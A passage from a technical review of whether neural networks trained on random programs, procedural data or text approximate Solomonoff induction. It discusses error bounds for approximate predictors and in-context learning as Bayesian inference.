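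Q also has to be a proper probability distribution. If Q gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 4^(−ℓ), the two one-bit extensions of any program together have only half that program's weight. The researchers show that the resulting predictor fails on fair coin flips because its probability for the bit that occurs falls below 1/3 infinitely often, whereas the ordinary universal prior's probability approaches 1/2.

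To apply the theorem, the team fitted a simple model, in which the probability of each instruction depends on the previous two, to the programs with interesting outputs. Programs drawn from this model gave interesting outputs 2.5% of the time, up from 0.02%. The team had not yet retrained its networks on these programs when the paper appeared, so the results below are for networks trained on programs made of uniformly random instructions.

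The theorem justifies such adjustments but doesn't show that they are harmless. Choosing Q amounts to choosing the universal machine, and a universal prior can still give very little weight to the patterns that matter for some task. Grau-Moya and colleagues hope to choose Q to favor programs relevant to human tasks, since their current machine does not necessarily give these a high probability.

### How well the networks predicted program output

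The networks were simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, transformers, and recurrent networks with an added stack or memory tape. Each architecture came in three sizes, and each size was trained from three random starting points. The transformers ranged from 6,498 to 4.7 million parameters, and the largest had ten times as many parameters as the largest LSTM. All the networks are tiny compared with current language models.

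The BrainPhoque programs in this experiment take no input, so each program determines its output. A predictor that knew the program would have no loss, so a network's regret equals its log loss. On 6,000 new sequences, larger networks generally had lower regret. The plots show average regrets of roughly 70 bits per sequence or less, whereas guessing uniformly among the 17 symbols would give a loss of 1,046 bits on a full-length output. Regret increased with program length.

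This is a large improvement over guessing, but the average is almost no evidence about elaborate programs. If 1 program in 5,000 gives an interesting output, a test set of 6,000 contains about one. The rise in regret with program length is more informative. It suggests that the networks succeeded mainly on simple programs, although the ideal predictor's loss would also rise with program length.

The researchers point out that the training data are also narrower than the universal prior because the programs take no input. In Solomonoff's theory, a program can read random bits while it runs, so the prior includes random sources such as a bent coin. Without random bits, a BrainPhoque program needs separate instructions for nearly every symbol of a random-looking sequence. The theoretical guarantee for random sources therefore does not apply to a network trained on these data, even if training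 is perfect.

### Comparison with an upper bound on the ideal loss

The team calculated an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff induction as a comparison, because the loss itself can't be computed. A sequence's probability under the prior is at least the probability of any single program that prints it, so this loss is at most 2.81 bits times the number of instructions in that program. They used the program that had generated the sequence, after removing pairs of instructions that cancel each other, unmatched brackets, and instructions that first ran after the last symbol was printed. This often shortened the program by a third. For `+[.-.+]`, which contains none of these, the bound is 19.7 bits.

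Every network had a lower average loss than the average bound. The researchers consider this non-trivial because the bound uses the program behind each sequence, which the networks could not access. But the bound also counts all the bits needed to specify that program, including any wasted instructions that the simplification misses. For example, `>+>+[.]` prints an endless sequence of ones. Its first two instructions are useless, but no rule removes them, so the bound is again 19.7 bits. The program `+[.]` prints the same sequence, so the ideal loss cannot exceed 11.2 bits. The ideal loss is lower still because the prior adds up the probabilities of all the programs that print ones.

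A network that predicts such common outputs with suitably high probability can easily beat the bound without coming close to the ideal. Suppose the average bound were 60 bits and a network's average loss were 40. The network would be nearly perfect if the ideal loss were 38 bits, but its loss would be four times the ideal if the ideal were 10. Nobody knows how far the bound lies above the ideal, so beating it doesn't show which case holds. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the bound as quite loose and think that a meaningfully tighter one would require much more computation.

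### Transfer to formal-language tasks and Markov sources

Networks that had learned something close to universal prediction should also do well on sequences that did not come from BrainPhoque. The team tested this on 15 tasks from the Chomsky hierarchy, a classification of formal languages by the kind of memory needed to process them. The tasks included reversing a string, adding binary numbers, and sorting. Each test sequence contained a series of inputs paired with their correct outputs, and the team scored only the predictions of the outputs.

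The transformers trained on program data transferred best, but they were only slightly more accurate than guessing uniformly among all 17 symbols. That baseline is low, at about 6%. On a task with two possible answers, a predictor that had learned only which symbols appear as answers would be right about half the time. The small gain may therefore reflect simple heuristics, such as predicting symbols that have already appeared, at least as much as reusable algorithms.

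For the test on Markov sources, the team retrained LSTMs and transformers on programs with a two-symbol alphabet. This time the LSTMs transferred best. The baseline was again uniform guessing, and the networks beat it, so they learned some useful prediction skills from the program data. But half of the Markov sources are single coins, for which counting the symbols is enough, so a comparison with a simple frequency counter would have better shown whether those skills go beyond counting.

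Among networks trained directly on the formal-language tasks, the largest transformer performed best by a clear margin, so the architecture can learn at least some of the required computations. The difficulty seems to be learning them from random programs, most of which never compute anything similar.

### Beyond 256 symbols

The team also ran the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. As on Markov sources, the transformers failed soon after symbol 256, and the LSTMs performed best. Transformers of every size often made predictions ten times worse than those of the other networks. Transformers trained on the formal-language tasks failed in the same way.

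Grau-Moya and colleagues think the main cause is probably the positional encoding. Attention alone does not register the order of its inputs, so a transformer needs an added signal for each position. Their transformer used a different list of sine and cosine values for each position. The lists for positions after 256 never occurred in training, so the layers above could not learn how to respond to them. An LSTM reads its input in order and needs no such signal.

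The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it, because all the transformers used the same kind of encoding. The clearest test would be to retrain the same transformer on the same programs with a different encoding. The paper cites Ruoss and colleagues (2023), who found that randomized positional encodings improve length generalization, which supports the explanation for other tasks. It also cites Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that transformers can generalize to longer sequences but not robustly.

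Positional encodings cannot fully explain the failure, because the recurrent networks have none and their predictions also got worse after symbol 256, though usually less sharply. The training objective is a simpler explanation that applies to every architecture. The limited prior assigns no probability to outputs longer than 256 symbols, and the training loss never includes a prediction beyond that point. A network can therefore reach the lowest possible loss with a method that works only up to symbol 256, and the convergence proof would still hold.

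### Bloem's universal pre-training

The BrainPhoque experiment measured prediction on artificial sequences. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, asked whether randomly generated data can also prepare a network for real text and code before it has seen any. Bloem argues that a network needs structure to learn from. Pure noise has the most information and the least structure, but running it through a random computation removes some of the information and introduces patterns. This is consistent with the theorem of information theory that computation cannot add information to random noise.

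Bloem used randomly initialized LSTMs as the random computations, in place of programs written in a programming language. The procedure keeps a large store of sequences, each 512 characters long and using an alphabet of 256 characters. At the start, half of them repeat a single character and the other half are noise. Each round then has four steps:

1. Create an LSTM with random parameters, which never receives any training.
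2. Take some sequences from the store. For each one, have the LSTM generate a new sequence, character by character, while it reads the old one.
3. Put the new sequences back in the store, after replacing a few with fresh noise or repeated characters.
4. Train a transformer to predict the characters in a random selection from the store.

Because new sequences return to the store, some of them pass through many different LSTMs. Bloem found that this repetition improved the results.

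The theory behind repetition starts from a simple inequality. Write mₖ(x) for the probability that x comes out after k rounds of random computation, and suppose that one of the possible computations copies its input unchanged, with probability c. An additional round then leaves the sequence as it was with probability at least c, so

mₖ₊₁(x) ≥ c · mₖ(x)

By the same reasoning as for Bayesian mixtures, a predictor that matches mₖ₊₁ has a regret of at most log₂(1/c) bits relative to one that matches mₖ. More rounds can therefore add new kinds of structure with a limited increase in loss.

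Bloem then shows that suitable LSTMs can imitate a universal Turing machine. Some LSTM can carry out one step of the machine, and slightly different parameters give the same result after rounding. A random LSTM therefore carries out the step with some positive probability r. Passing a sequence through n such LSTMs runs the machine for n steps. Allowing one more round to set up the machine and another to read out its result, with probabilities a and b, gives

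mₙ₊₂(x) ≥ a · b · rⁿ · (probability that the machine prints x within n steps)

The factor rⁿ makes this guarantee weak. It allows a regret of n · log₂(1/r) bits, which grows with every step of the machine. Uniform guessing on a 512-character sequence gives a loss of 4,096 bits. For a computation of 1,000 steps, the guarantee is better than guessing only if r exceeds about 1/17, and a random network presumably performs an exact Turing-machine step far less often than that. As Bloem notes, rⁿ also approaches zero as n grows, so the result does not extend to a machine with unlimited time. He grants that the word "universal" slightly overstates what the experiments achieve.

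### Results on text and code

Bloem trained transformers of several sizes on about 20 million random sequences. He then tested them, without further training, on Wikipedia, a German book, program code, and several artificial sources. He compared them with a baseline Markov model that used up to five preceding characters and learned only from the context the transformer was given. He tuned the Markov model's settings separately for each dataset.

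On the real data, the transformers did much better than chance, which is 8 bits per character, and substantially better than the Markov model. Larger transformers did better still. Since they had never seen English or code, they must have learned ways of picking up regularities from the context. Bloem's example of such a general regularity is that characters that are frequent at the start of a text tend to remain frequent later. However, the Markov model is a fairly weak baseline, because 512 characters provide little data for estimating which character follows each combination of five. Context tree weighting and some other methods combine short and long contexts better.

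The Markov model did better than the transformers on most of the artificial sources. One of these sources repeatedly prints six random bits followed by the same six bits in reverse order. The second half of each group is predictable, so the best possible predictor loses 0.5 bits per character. The transformers did not solve it. This is strong evidence against calling them universal predictors, because a very short program describes the source and Solomonoff induction would identify it quickly. The transformers seem to have learned skills that help them predict natural data, without learning some very simple algorithms.

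To see whether the benefit survives training on real data, Bloem continued to train one of the transformers on either Wikipedia or the Linux source code. The baseline was the same architecture with fresh random parameters. The pretrained model reached a given level of performance about a million training sequences sooner, but both models ended up at a similar loss. With a higher learning rate, they reached exactly the same loss, though both were occasionally unstable.

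The saving also leaves out the computation used in pretraining. The model was pretrained on 20 million random sequences, about twenty for every real sequence it saved. If a training step takes the same computation in both phases, the method saves computation only when the pretrained model is used for more than about twenty tasks. It could be worthwhile for fewer tasks where real data are scarce, which is the situation Bloem has in mind.

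The pretrained model also kept much of its ability on the other datasets after further training on Wikipedia or Linux, so random pretraining may help with unfamiliar data even when it does not improve the final loss on familiar data. Bloem leaves measuring the size of this effect to later work. He found that training on Wikipedia or Linux alone improved predictions on the other datasets, and suggests that such varied data may themselves roughly approximate a universal source.

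Bloem also pretrained on output from the random programs of Grau-Moya and colleagues, raising the limits on memory, program length, and running time by factors of 10, 50, and 250. The random LSTMs worked better. He suggests this may be because graphics processors run LSTMs efficiently, which allows more computation in the same time, or because the LSTMs' typical outputs are more similar to natural language. If the second reason is right, the training data helps because its prior happens to suit text, and a source closer to the universal prior in theory could work worse in practice.

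### Pretraining on other procedural data

Other researchers generate training data with simple rules chosen for their usefulness, a method known as procedural pretraining. In one example that Bloem discusses, transformers trained on artificial tables drawn from a carefully designed prior performed well at classification and regression on real tables. In another, a dataset of fractals helped to pretrain an image model. The designers of these sources looked for a large variety of structure that was likely to transfer, rather than trying to cover all programs.

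*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trains language models on data from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly change according to their neighbors' states. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule for these changes is a small neural network. Some cellular automata with very simple rules can carry out any computation, so cellular automata are a natural alternative to random programs as a source of training data. But a random rule may not have this property, and training on many automata does not by itself give a universal prior.

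*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) generates data with simple algorithms and cellular automata and uses it as a complement to ordinary training data, whereas much of the earlier work, including Bloem's, used such data as a substitute. It reports that procedural data can give a model abilities that ordinary data do not, and that the benefits persist after further training on specific tasks. Bloem's results do not support a claim this strong, because his pretrained model and its baseline converged to a similar loss. The two findings are compatible, since a model can gain a particular skill without a visible change in its average loss on text.

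The same study found that different types of procedural data improve different algorithmic skills. A good approximation to Solomonoff induction should have all of these skills after a sufficiently long context, whichever universal machine supplied its prior. The differences therefore suggest that the networks learned a limited set of reusable operations, such as copying or tracking nested brackets. The study lists combining several types of procedural data as a next step, and Bloem similarly proposes feeding the output of random programs into random LSTMs.

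## What a small training error costs a universal predictor

The convergence proof for networks trained on random programs assumes perfect training, which Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic. A real network always has a somewhat higher loss than the ideal mixture. Li and Teng studied how this excess loss affects Solomonoff's guarantee. They proved that a tiny excess does almost no harm on average over the training sources but can do enormous harm on a single rare source.

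### The size of the shortfall

Li and Teng assume that the KL divergence D(ξ‖ρ) between the ideal mixture ξ and the trained network ρ is at most η bits. This divergence is the network's expected log loss above the minimum, summed over the whole sequence, so it can be large even when the excess per token is small. An excess of 0.001 bits per token gives an η of 10 bits over a 10,000-token document. An η of 0.01 bits over the same document would require an average excess of a millionth of a bit per token.

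Small networks come close to such values on short sequences from simple sources. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* puts the difference in total loss between network and exact predictor at around 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) over 256 symbols for the coins with changing bias that Genewein and colleagues used. The review attributes such gaps to limited network size, limited training data and imperfect optimization, and warns that the gaps may be substantial in practice. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, 2026) reports an optimization failure in which standard optimizers, starting from random parameters, did not find a simple solution to an algorithmic task even though the training objective favored it.

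### The bound for a single source

For every source μ with prior weight w in the mixture, Li and Teng prove that

total expected squared error of ρ on μ ≤ 1.10 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The left side is the same sum as in Solomonoff's bound. The log₂(1/w) term is the loss that even the ideal mixture incurs in identifying the source, and η/w is the additional loss from imperfect training.

The division by w arises because training averages the loss over sequences from the mixture, which produces any given beginning of a sequence with at least w times the probability that μ does. If w is one in a million, a mistake that the network makes on every sequence from μ may add only a millionth of its size to the average loss. Mistakes that total η/w on μ can therefore fit within an overall excess of η.

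With η = 0.01 and w = 2⁻²⁰, the ideal term is 20, while η/w is about 10,500. Under the universal prior, w is roughly 2^(−K(μ)), so η/w doubles with each extra bit of program length, and halving η offsets only one bit. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error is 693, while the bound for the approximate predictor with η = 0.01 is around 10²⁹⁹.

This is still finite, so a predictor that satisfied the condition over an unlimited sequence would eventually predict every computable source well. But no network can satisfy it for the full universal prior, because every computable predictor fails forever on some computable sequence. In practice, the theorem applies to sequences of limited length or to mixtures over fewer sources.

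### The rare-prefix construction

Li and Teng show that the η/w term is unavoidable by building a predictor that reaches it, up to a constant factor:

1. Choose a source μ that always prints the same sequence of bits, and a beginning y of that sequence that hardly any other source in the mixture prints. Let q be the mixture's probability for y. It is at least w, because μ alone contributes that much.
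2. Copy all the mixture's predictions, except for the next N symbols of μ's sequence after y. There, give 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each.
3. Each change costs at most 1 bit of expected extra loss, and only in sequences that begin with y. The total KL divergence is therefore at most qN.
4. Set N to η/q, rounded down, which keeps the divergence within η.

Every sequence from μ begins with y, so all N altered predictions are bad on this source. Each adds 1/2 to the squared error, 1/4 for each of the two symbols.

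If q is also 2⁻²⁰, N is 10,485. About one training sequence in a million begins with y. The predictor's loss on such a sequence is up to 10,485 bits higher, but its average loss over all sequences rises by only 0.01 bits. In a run of 64 million sequences, the number Grau-Moya and colleagues used, about 61 would begin with y. The predictor's total squared error on μ is at least 5,242, whereas the ideal mixture's is at most 14.

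The example depends on q being close to w. If other sources also print y and q is 2⁻¹⁰, the same η allows only ten bad predictions. For the universal prior, Li and Teng prove that infinitely many sources have a suitable beginning. They consider sources that print a string of m ones, a zero and m further bits, then zeros forever. The opening ones mark the string's length, so a program does not need extra bits to store it. There are 2^m such strings, so at least one of them has no program shorter than m bits. The mixture's probability for that string is of the same order as the weight of the source that prints it, as the construction requires.

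The length of the sequence also limits the damage. In a 256-symbol sequence, only 236 predictions remain after a 20-symbol beginning, and if q is 2⁻²⁰, spoiling all of them adds at most 0.000225 bits of error. But an η of 0.01 is then enough to spoil the predictions for 44 such sources.

### The average over the training sources

The result is very different when the error is an average over sources, each weighted by its prior weight. Li and Teng derive an exact equation:

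average error of ρ = average error of ξ + total expected squared difference between ξ and ρ

After any context, the mixture's prediction is the posterior average of the sources' predictions. The mean squared distance from a set of numbers to any point equals their variance plus the squared distance from their mean to that point. Applying this identity at every step gives the equation. The equation's last term is at most η ln 2, or 0.007 when η is 0.01. The spoiled predictor stays within this limit because its error of 5,242 on a source of weight 2⁻²⁰ adds only 0.005 to the average.

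Averaging the single-source bounds would not give this result, because each source would contribute w × η/w = η, and the sum over infinitely many sources would be infinite. The single-source bound describes the worst predictor for each source separately, but one predictor cannot be that bad on all of them, because its weighted errors must sum to at most η.

The average-case result holds for squared error and KL divergence but fails for the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. Suppose a source prints only ones with probability 3/4 and only zeros otherwise. The mixture assigns probability 0.75 to the first symbol being 1, but assigning 0.9 would minimize the average squared Hellinger distance. Because the mixture is not optimal by this measure, a small departure from the mixture can raise the average error in proportion to √η, which is much larger than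 η when η is small.

### Benchmarks and other test distributions

Test tasks rarely occur in the same proportions as the training data. Suppose that no source has more than C times its training weight in the test. Li and Teng then compare the network with the ideal mixture for the test distribution and show that its average excess error is at most

ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))²

which is of order log C + Cη. With η = 0.01, the bound takes these values:

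| Test distribution | C | Bound on excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1 | 0.007 |
| No source more than twice as common | 2 | 0.9 |
| Only a family with a thousandth of the training weight | 1,000 | 28 |
| Only one source of weight 2⁻²⁰ | 1,048,576 | 7,900 |

The log C term remains even with perfect training, because the network still has to infer from the context that the selection of sources is unusual.

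A benchmark that averages over many tasks, most of them common in training, has a fairly small C. A model can score well on it and still fail severely on individual rare tasks. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models do both, though the theorems show only that both can happen. A rare task may also be hard because the prompt contains too little information, which would make it hard for the ideal mixture too. Li and Teng point to a closer empirical parallel in distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's predictions. Earlier studies found that distillation can improve average performance while worsening it for underrepresented groups.

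The choice of universal machine matters more for an approximate predictor than for an exact one. If programs for one machine need up to c extra bits on another, C can be as large as 4^c. For exact Solomonoff induction, testing under the other machine's prior adds error that grows only in proportion to c. Imperfect training adds a term of order 4^c η, which is already about 10,500 for c = 10 and η = 0.01. An emulator for a realistic machine would probably be much longer than 10 bits.

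### Adding synthetic data

The same bound is a reason to add training data for important but rare tasks. If a fraction λ of the training sequences comes from a chosen family, C for that family is at most 1/λ, however rare it was before. Drawing 1% of the training sequences from the single source in the table lowers its bound from 7,900 to 8.9. The bound for the original distribution rises only from 0.007 to 0.034, because the original sources keep 99% of their weight.

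Li and Teng also apply the calculation to fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on particular tasks. Mixing in some of the original data, known as replay, can reduce forgetting. With 1% replay, the bound for the original distribution is 8.9. A larger share lowers this bound but is worse for the new tasks.

These figures assume that η stays at 0.01 after the change. A network of limited size may fit a broader mixture less accurately, and the theory does not predict by how much. An experiment would have to measure η again for each mixture.

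Li and Teng also see support for adding the output of random programs to real-world data. Such data give every computable source some weight, but the weight is tiny for a complex source. If 1% of the training data came from the universal prior, that 1% would give a source with a 20-bit program a weight of about 2⁻²⁷, and η/w would be about a million. The argument supports adding data aimed at a known family of tasks much more strongly than it supports adding random programs to protect against every possible failure.

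Languages with little available text give a rough illustration. Mohlala's *UCT Researchers Build AI Model That Covers All 11 South African Languages* describes MzansiLM, which University of Cape Town researchers trained on those languages. It outperformed much larger open models on several benchmarks in those languages, which fits the idea that a family's share of training matters, although the models also differed in other ways. But TechRadar's *A transformative moment* covers a study by the language-services company RWS in which Google's Gemini Pro scored above 4.5 out of 5 in Kinyarwanda, a language with about 12 million speakers. The article attributes improved performance in rare languages to patterns shared between languages. The worst-case bound doesn't account for such sharing, so it may be far too pessimistic for sources that resemble common ones.

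### Whether trained networks fail this way

Li and Teng specified the predictions in the rare-prefix construction by hand, and a trained network seems unlikely to learn anything quite like them. In their example, the source prints only zeros after y, and many other sources also print long runs of zeros. A network uses the same parameters in every context, so learning to continue such runs elsewhere would presumably help it predict the zeros after y too.

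Some indirect evidence suggests that errors in language models are spread more evenly. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports on an analysis of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The MIT researchers found that the models represent all tokens, including rare ones, in overlapping form, so the error comes mainly from interference between tokens. If the models had dropped the rare tokens, the error would have been concentrated on those tokens. But a source is a whole process for generating text, and a model can represent every token well and still predict a rare source badly.

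The higher regret that Grau-Moya and colleagues measured on longer programs cannot settle the question, because the ideal predictor's loss also rises with program length. Researchers could test this better by training a network on a mixture they can calculate exactly, estimating η, and measuring the excess error separately on sources of different weights.

Training on a finite number of sequences can also make η infinite. In Li and Teng's example, a learner must choose between two models of a fair coin, one that gives heads a probability of 0 and one that gives it a probability of 1/4. If all m training tosses land tails, which happens with probability 2^(−m), the learner picks the first model and has infinite loss when heads occurs. The expected KL divergence is therefore infinite for every m. Standard language models give every token a positive probability, so their losses are finite but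 can still be very large.

Li and Teng handle finite data by replacing the KL divergence with the total squared difference between ξ and ρ, which is always finite on a sequence of fixed length. Their main bounds still hold, with different constants. The expected contribution of limited data then shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences, but the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If all 256-bit sequences are possible, the rarest has a probability of at most 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the bound is uninformative until there are more than roughly 2⁵¹² training sequences. The result also assumes that training and test sequences have the same length, so it does not cover length generalization.

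Li's earlier *Notes on the Inductive Reasoning Ability of Transformers (approximate MDL perspective)* (2026) studied a question closer to the training claim. Minimum description length (MDL) selects the single model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. Li proved that the total squared error stays finite if the selected model's description is only slightly longer than the shortest, and that a smaller excess reduces the data needed to find an accurate model. Updating the model less often increases the cumulative error, which is relevant to language models whose parameters stay fixed after training.

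Li and Teng disclose that they used AI tools to help develop and draft all their proofs, which they then checked and revised. There seems to be no published reply yet. The rare-prefix argument, at least, is short enough to check by hand.

They also propose two changes to training that would make rare failures more visible. One is to divide the training sources into categories and minimize the excess loss of the worst category, which bounds the average error within each category, however small the category is. The network can still fail on individual sources within a category. It doesn't need category labels once trained.

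The other method is to minimize the average of the squared log loss of whole sequences. In the 10,485-symbol example, the spoiled predictions raise the ordinary average loss by 0.01 but the average squared loss by about 105, so training would penalize them much more heavily. The resulting bound grows with the square root of η/w, where η now measures the excess squared loss. However, the Bayesian mixture is generally no longer optimal for this objective, and the bound includes a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Li and Teng did not test either method on a trained network.

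## Whether in-context learning in language models is Bayesian inference

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the training sources and could often calculate the ideal predictor. A language model trains on documents that people wrote, and its prompts may not resemble any of them. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suggested how such a model could still learn from examples in a prompt.

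### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie and colleagues suppose that every pretraining document has a hidden concept that shapes the whole text. In short biographies, for instance, a name usually comes first, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts such a document better if it can infer from the first sentences what kind of document it is, so training favors this inference. Now suppose a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". The same inference makes "Polish" the likely next word. In symbols, the model's prediction is

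p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is the posterior average of a Bayesian mixture. The concepts are the hypotheses, and their frequencies in the pretraining data are the prior weights.

Prompts complicate this inference because they are unlike ordinary documents. A biography rarely jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name, so the junction between two such examples in a prompt is improbable text and can count as evidence for the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the most probable output still becomes the correct one as the number of examples grows, provided that each example contains more evidence for the right concept than its junction can contain against it.

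Suppose the biography concept has a prior weight of one in a thousand and a single rival has the rest. Each example is 8 times as probable under the biography concept as under the rival. If the junctions are neutral, five examples bring the odds to about 33 to 1 in favor of the biography concept. If each junction favors the rival by a factor of 4, each example only doubles the odds, and it takes ten examples to make them even. If each junction favors the rival by a factor of more than 8, additional examples make the prediction worse. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence but still have only one junction each.

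The theorem assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in that distribution. To study real networks, Xie and colleagues created GINC, an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Each document follows one of five concepts. A concept is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each state.

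Transformers and LSTMs trained on GINC became more accurate as prompts contained more and longer examples. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each, accuracy was 60% for a 4-layer transformer, 85% for a 16-layer transformer, and 96% for an LSTM. The variety of concepts in the training data seems to matter, as the theory predicts. When the training documents all shared one concept, additional examples did not help. In-context learning also failed after training on random transitions, even though these data included every possible pair of adjacent tokens.

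The LSTM had a slightly worse validation loss than the 16-layer transformer (1.35 versus 1.33) but was far more accurate on prompts. A likely reason is that prompts are so improbable under the pretraining distribution that they hardly affect the loss, which is the situation Li and Teng's bounds describe.

The networks failed on prompts from five new concepts. An ideal Bayesian would fail too, because a hypothesis with zero prior weight also has zero posterior weight. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes a more general version of this limit, in which some prompt can make the posterior concentrate on a task if and only if the task has positive weight in the training distribution.

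### Training on a limited number of tasks

Real networks can sometimes get past this limit. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression problems. Each task is a hidden list w of eight numbers. The context contains up to 16 inputs x, also lists of eight numbers, with outputs y = w·x + noise. The network predicts each output from the earlier pairs. Before training, the researchers drew M tasks from a normal distribution. Every training sequence used one of these tasks, with new inputs and noise.

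The predictor with the lowest training loss is a Bayesian whose prior covers only the M training tasks. It estimates w as a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−(sum of squared errors of wᵢ) / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in most of the experiments. The best predictor for new tasks is instead ridge regression, which is Bayesian with the whole normal distribution as its prior:

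ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the inputs, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits a line to the examples but pulls the estimate slightly towards zero.

For example, suppose each task is a single number w, the only training tasks are w = −1 and w = 2, and the new task is w = 1. After two examples with x = 1 and y = 1, the first predictor's estimate is almost exactly 2, because 2 fits better than −1. More examples bring its estimate even closer to this wrong value. Ridge regression estimates 0.89 after two examples and 0.98 after ten.

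With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the Bayesian restricted to those tasks and did badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression much faster than the restricted Bayesian's did. The effect of training on more sequences per task changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, more sequences brought the transformer closer to the restricted Bayesian, as one would expect from the meta-training theorem. Above it, more sequences brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though the restricted Bayesian has a lower training loss.

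The transformer could therefore solve new tasks only because it fell short of the training optimum. Imprecise memory of the training tasks does not explain this success. When Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the restricted prior with a narrow distribution over similar tasks and chose the best width, the transformer still did better on new tasks than Bayesian inference with the modified prior.

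A training set contains finitely many sources, and the exact mixture over them gives zero weight to every other source, whereas Solomonoff induction gives positive weight to every computable source. A network trained on finite data can therefore approach Solomonoff induction only by generalizing to a much wider class of sources. Its predictions must then differ from those of the exact mixture, which are optimal for the training data. Researchers who train on random programs can partly avoid this problem by generating new ones throughout training, but the supply of human text is limited.

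The threshold also grew slowly with the size of the problem, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space densely grows exponentially. This is encouraging, but the wider class still contains only linear functions, and the new tasks came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. The experiment provides no evidence that a network would generalize from linear functions to arbitrary programs.

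### Predicting which strategy a network learns

Two findings by Raventós and colleagues suggest that limited capacity plays a part. Penalizing large parameters during training lowered the threshold, and making small transformers larger raised it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this idea into a formula. They call the Bayesian restricted to the training tasks the memorizing predictor and the Bayesian with the wider prior the generalizing predictor. They then treat these two predictors as competing hypotheses, and model the network's output as a weighted average of their predictions. The weights depend on the odds

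ln(odds of memorizing) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the generalizing predictor's. The researchers estimate K_M and K_G, the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, by compressing the code and data each one needs. They fit the constants α, β, and γ to the network's predictions.

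The memorizing predictor has to store every training task, so its complexity grows with their number. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. As N grows, the advantage in loss can outweigh the complexity, and the network then switches to memorizing and loses its ability to solve new tasks. Raventós and colleagues had already measured when this reversal begins. In small transformers with up to 1,024 training tasks, the training step at which the predictions were closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives the time of the switch itself, when the log odds are zero:

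N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks increases the numerator and reduces ΔL, so the switch comes later. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple the time.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, classification, and predicting balls drawn from an urn. For the urns, the generalizing predictor counts the balls of each type and adds a small constant, as in Laplace's rule, while the memorizing predictor averages over the urns used in training. Across 72 variants of the experiments, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the network's predictions for regression. The rank correlation for the urns was 0.97, and the agreement for classification was 0.92. These results are impressive for a formula with three fitted constants, especially as it also predicted conditions left out of the fit.

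The researchers disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold. In the urn experiments, networks trained on many tasks still moved slowly towards memorizing, so the threshold may only mark the number of tasks beyond which the switch takes longer than anyone has trained. Raventós and colleagues had tested for this by training small transformers four times longer and found the same threshold, but that does not rule out a much later switch. According to the formula, the switching time can grow without limit as the two predictors become nearly identical on the training tasks, so the dispute may matter little in practice for very diverse data.

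The formula is also evidence about the training claim, because it gives each predictor a prior weight of 2^(−K^β), which resembles the universal prior. However, for an exact Bayesian learner, evidence would grow in proportion to N, not N^(1−α), and the universal prior has β = 1. In the experiments, β also decreased as the networks became wider, so the preference for simplicity depends on the network. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude cautiously that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian once these constraints are part of the model. The results support a preference for simplicity, but they are weak evidence for universal induction because there were only two candidate predictors, both chosen by the researchers.

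### The martingale test

Nobody can calculate the exact mixture for a large language model, because nobody knows which processes produced its training data. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) therefore tested a property that does not depend on the prior. It concerns exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as tosses of a single coin or patients in a drug trial. At any given point, a Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable must make the same forecast for every future observation, however far ahead. Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property.

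Take the coin of unknown bias again, after 7 heads in 10 tosses. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 8/12 on the next toss. If it lands heads, the probability for the toss after that rises to 9/13, and if it lands tails, the probability falls to 8/13. The average over both cases is

(8/12 × 9/13) + (4/12 × 8/13) = 8/12

Simulating the next toss does not change a Bayesian predictor's forecast on average. A predictor that also starts at 8/12 might react too strongly, moving to 0.8 after heads and 0.6 after tails. Its average forecast for the second toss is then 0.733, up from 0.667, although there are no new data, only simulated tosses. Falck and colleagues call such drift "introspective hallucination".

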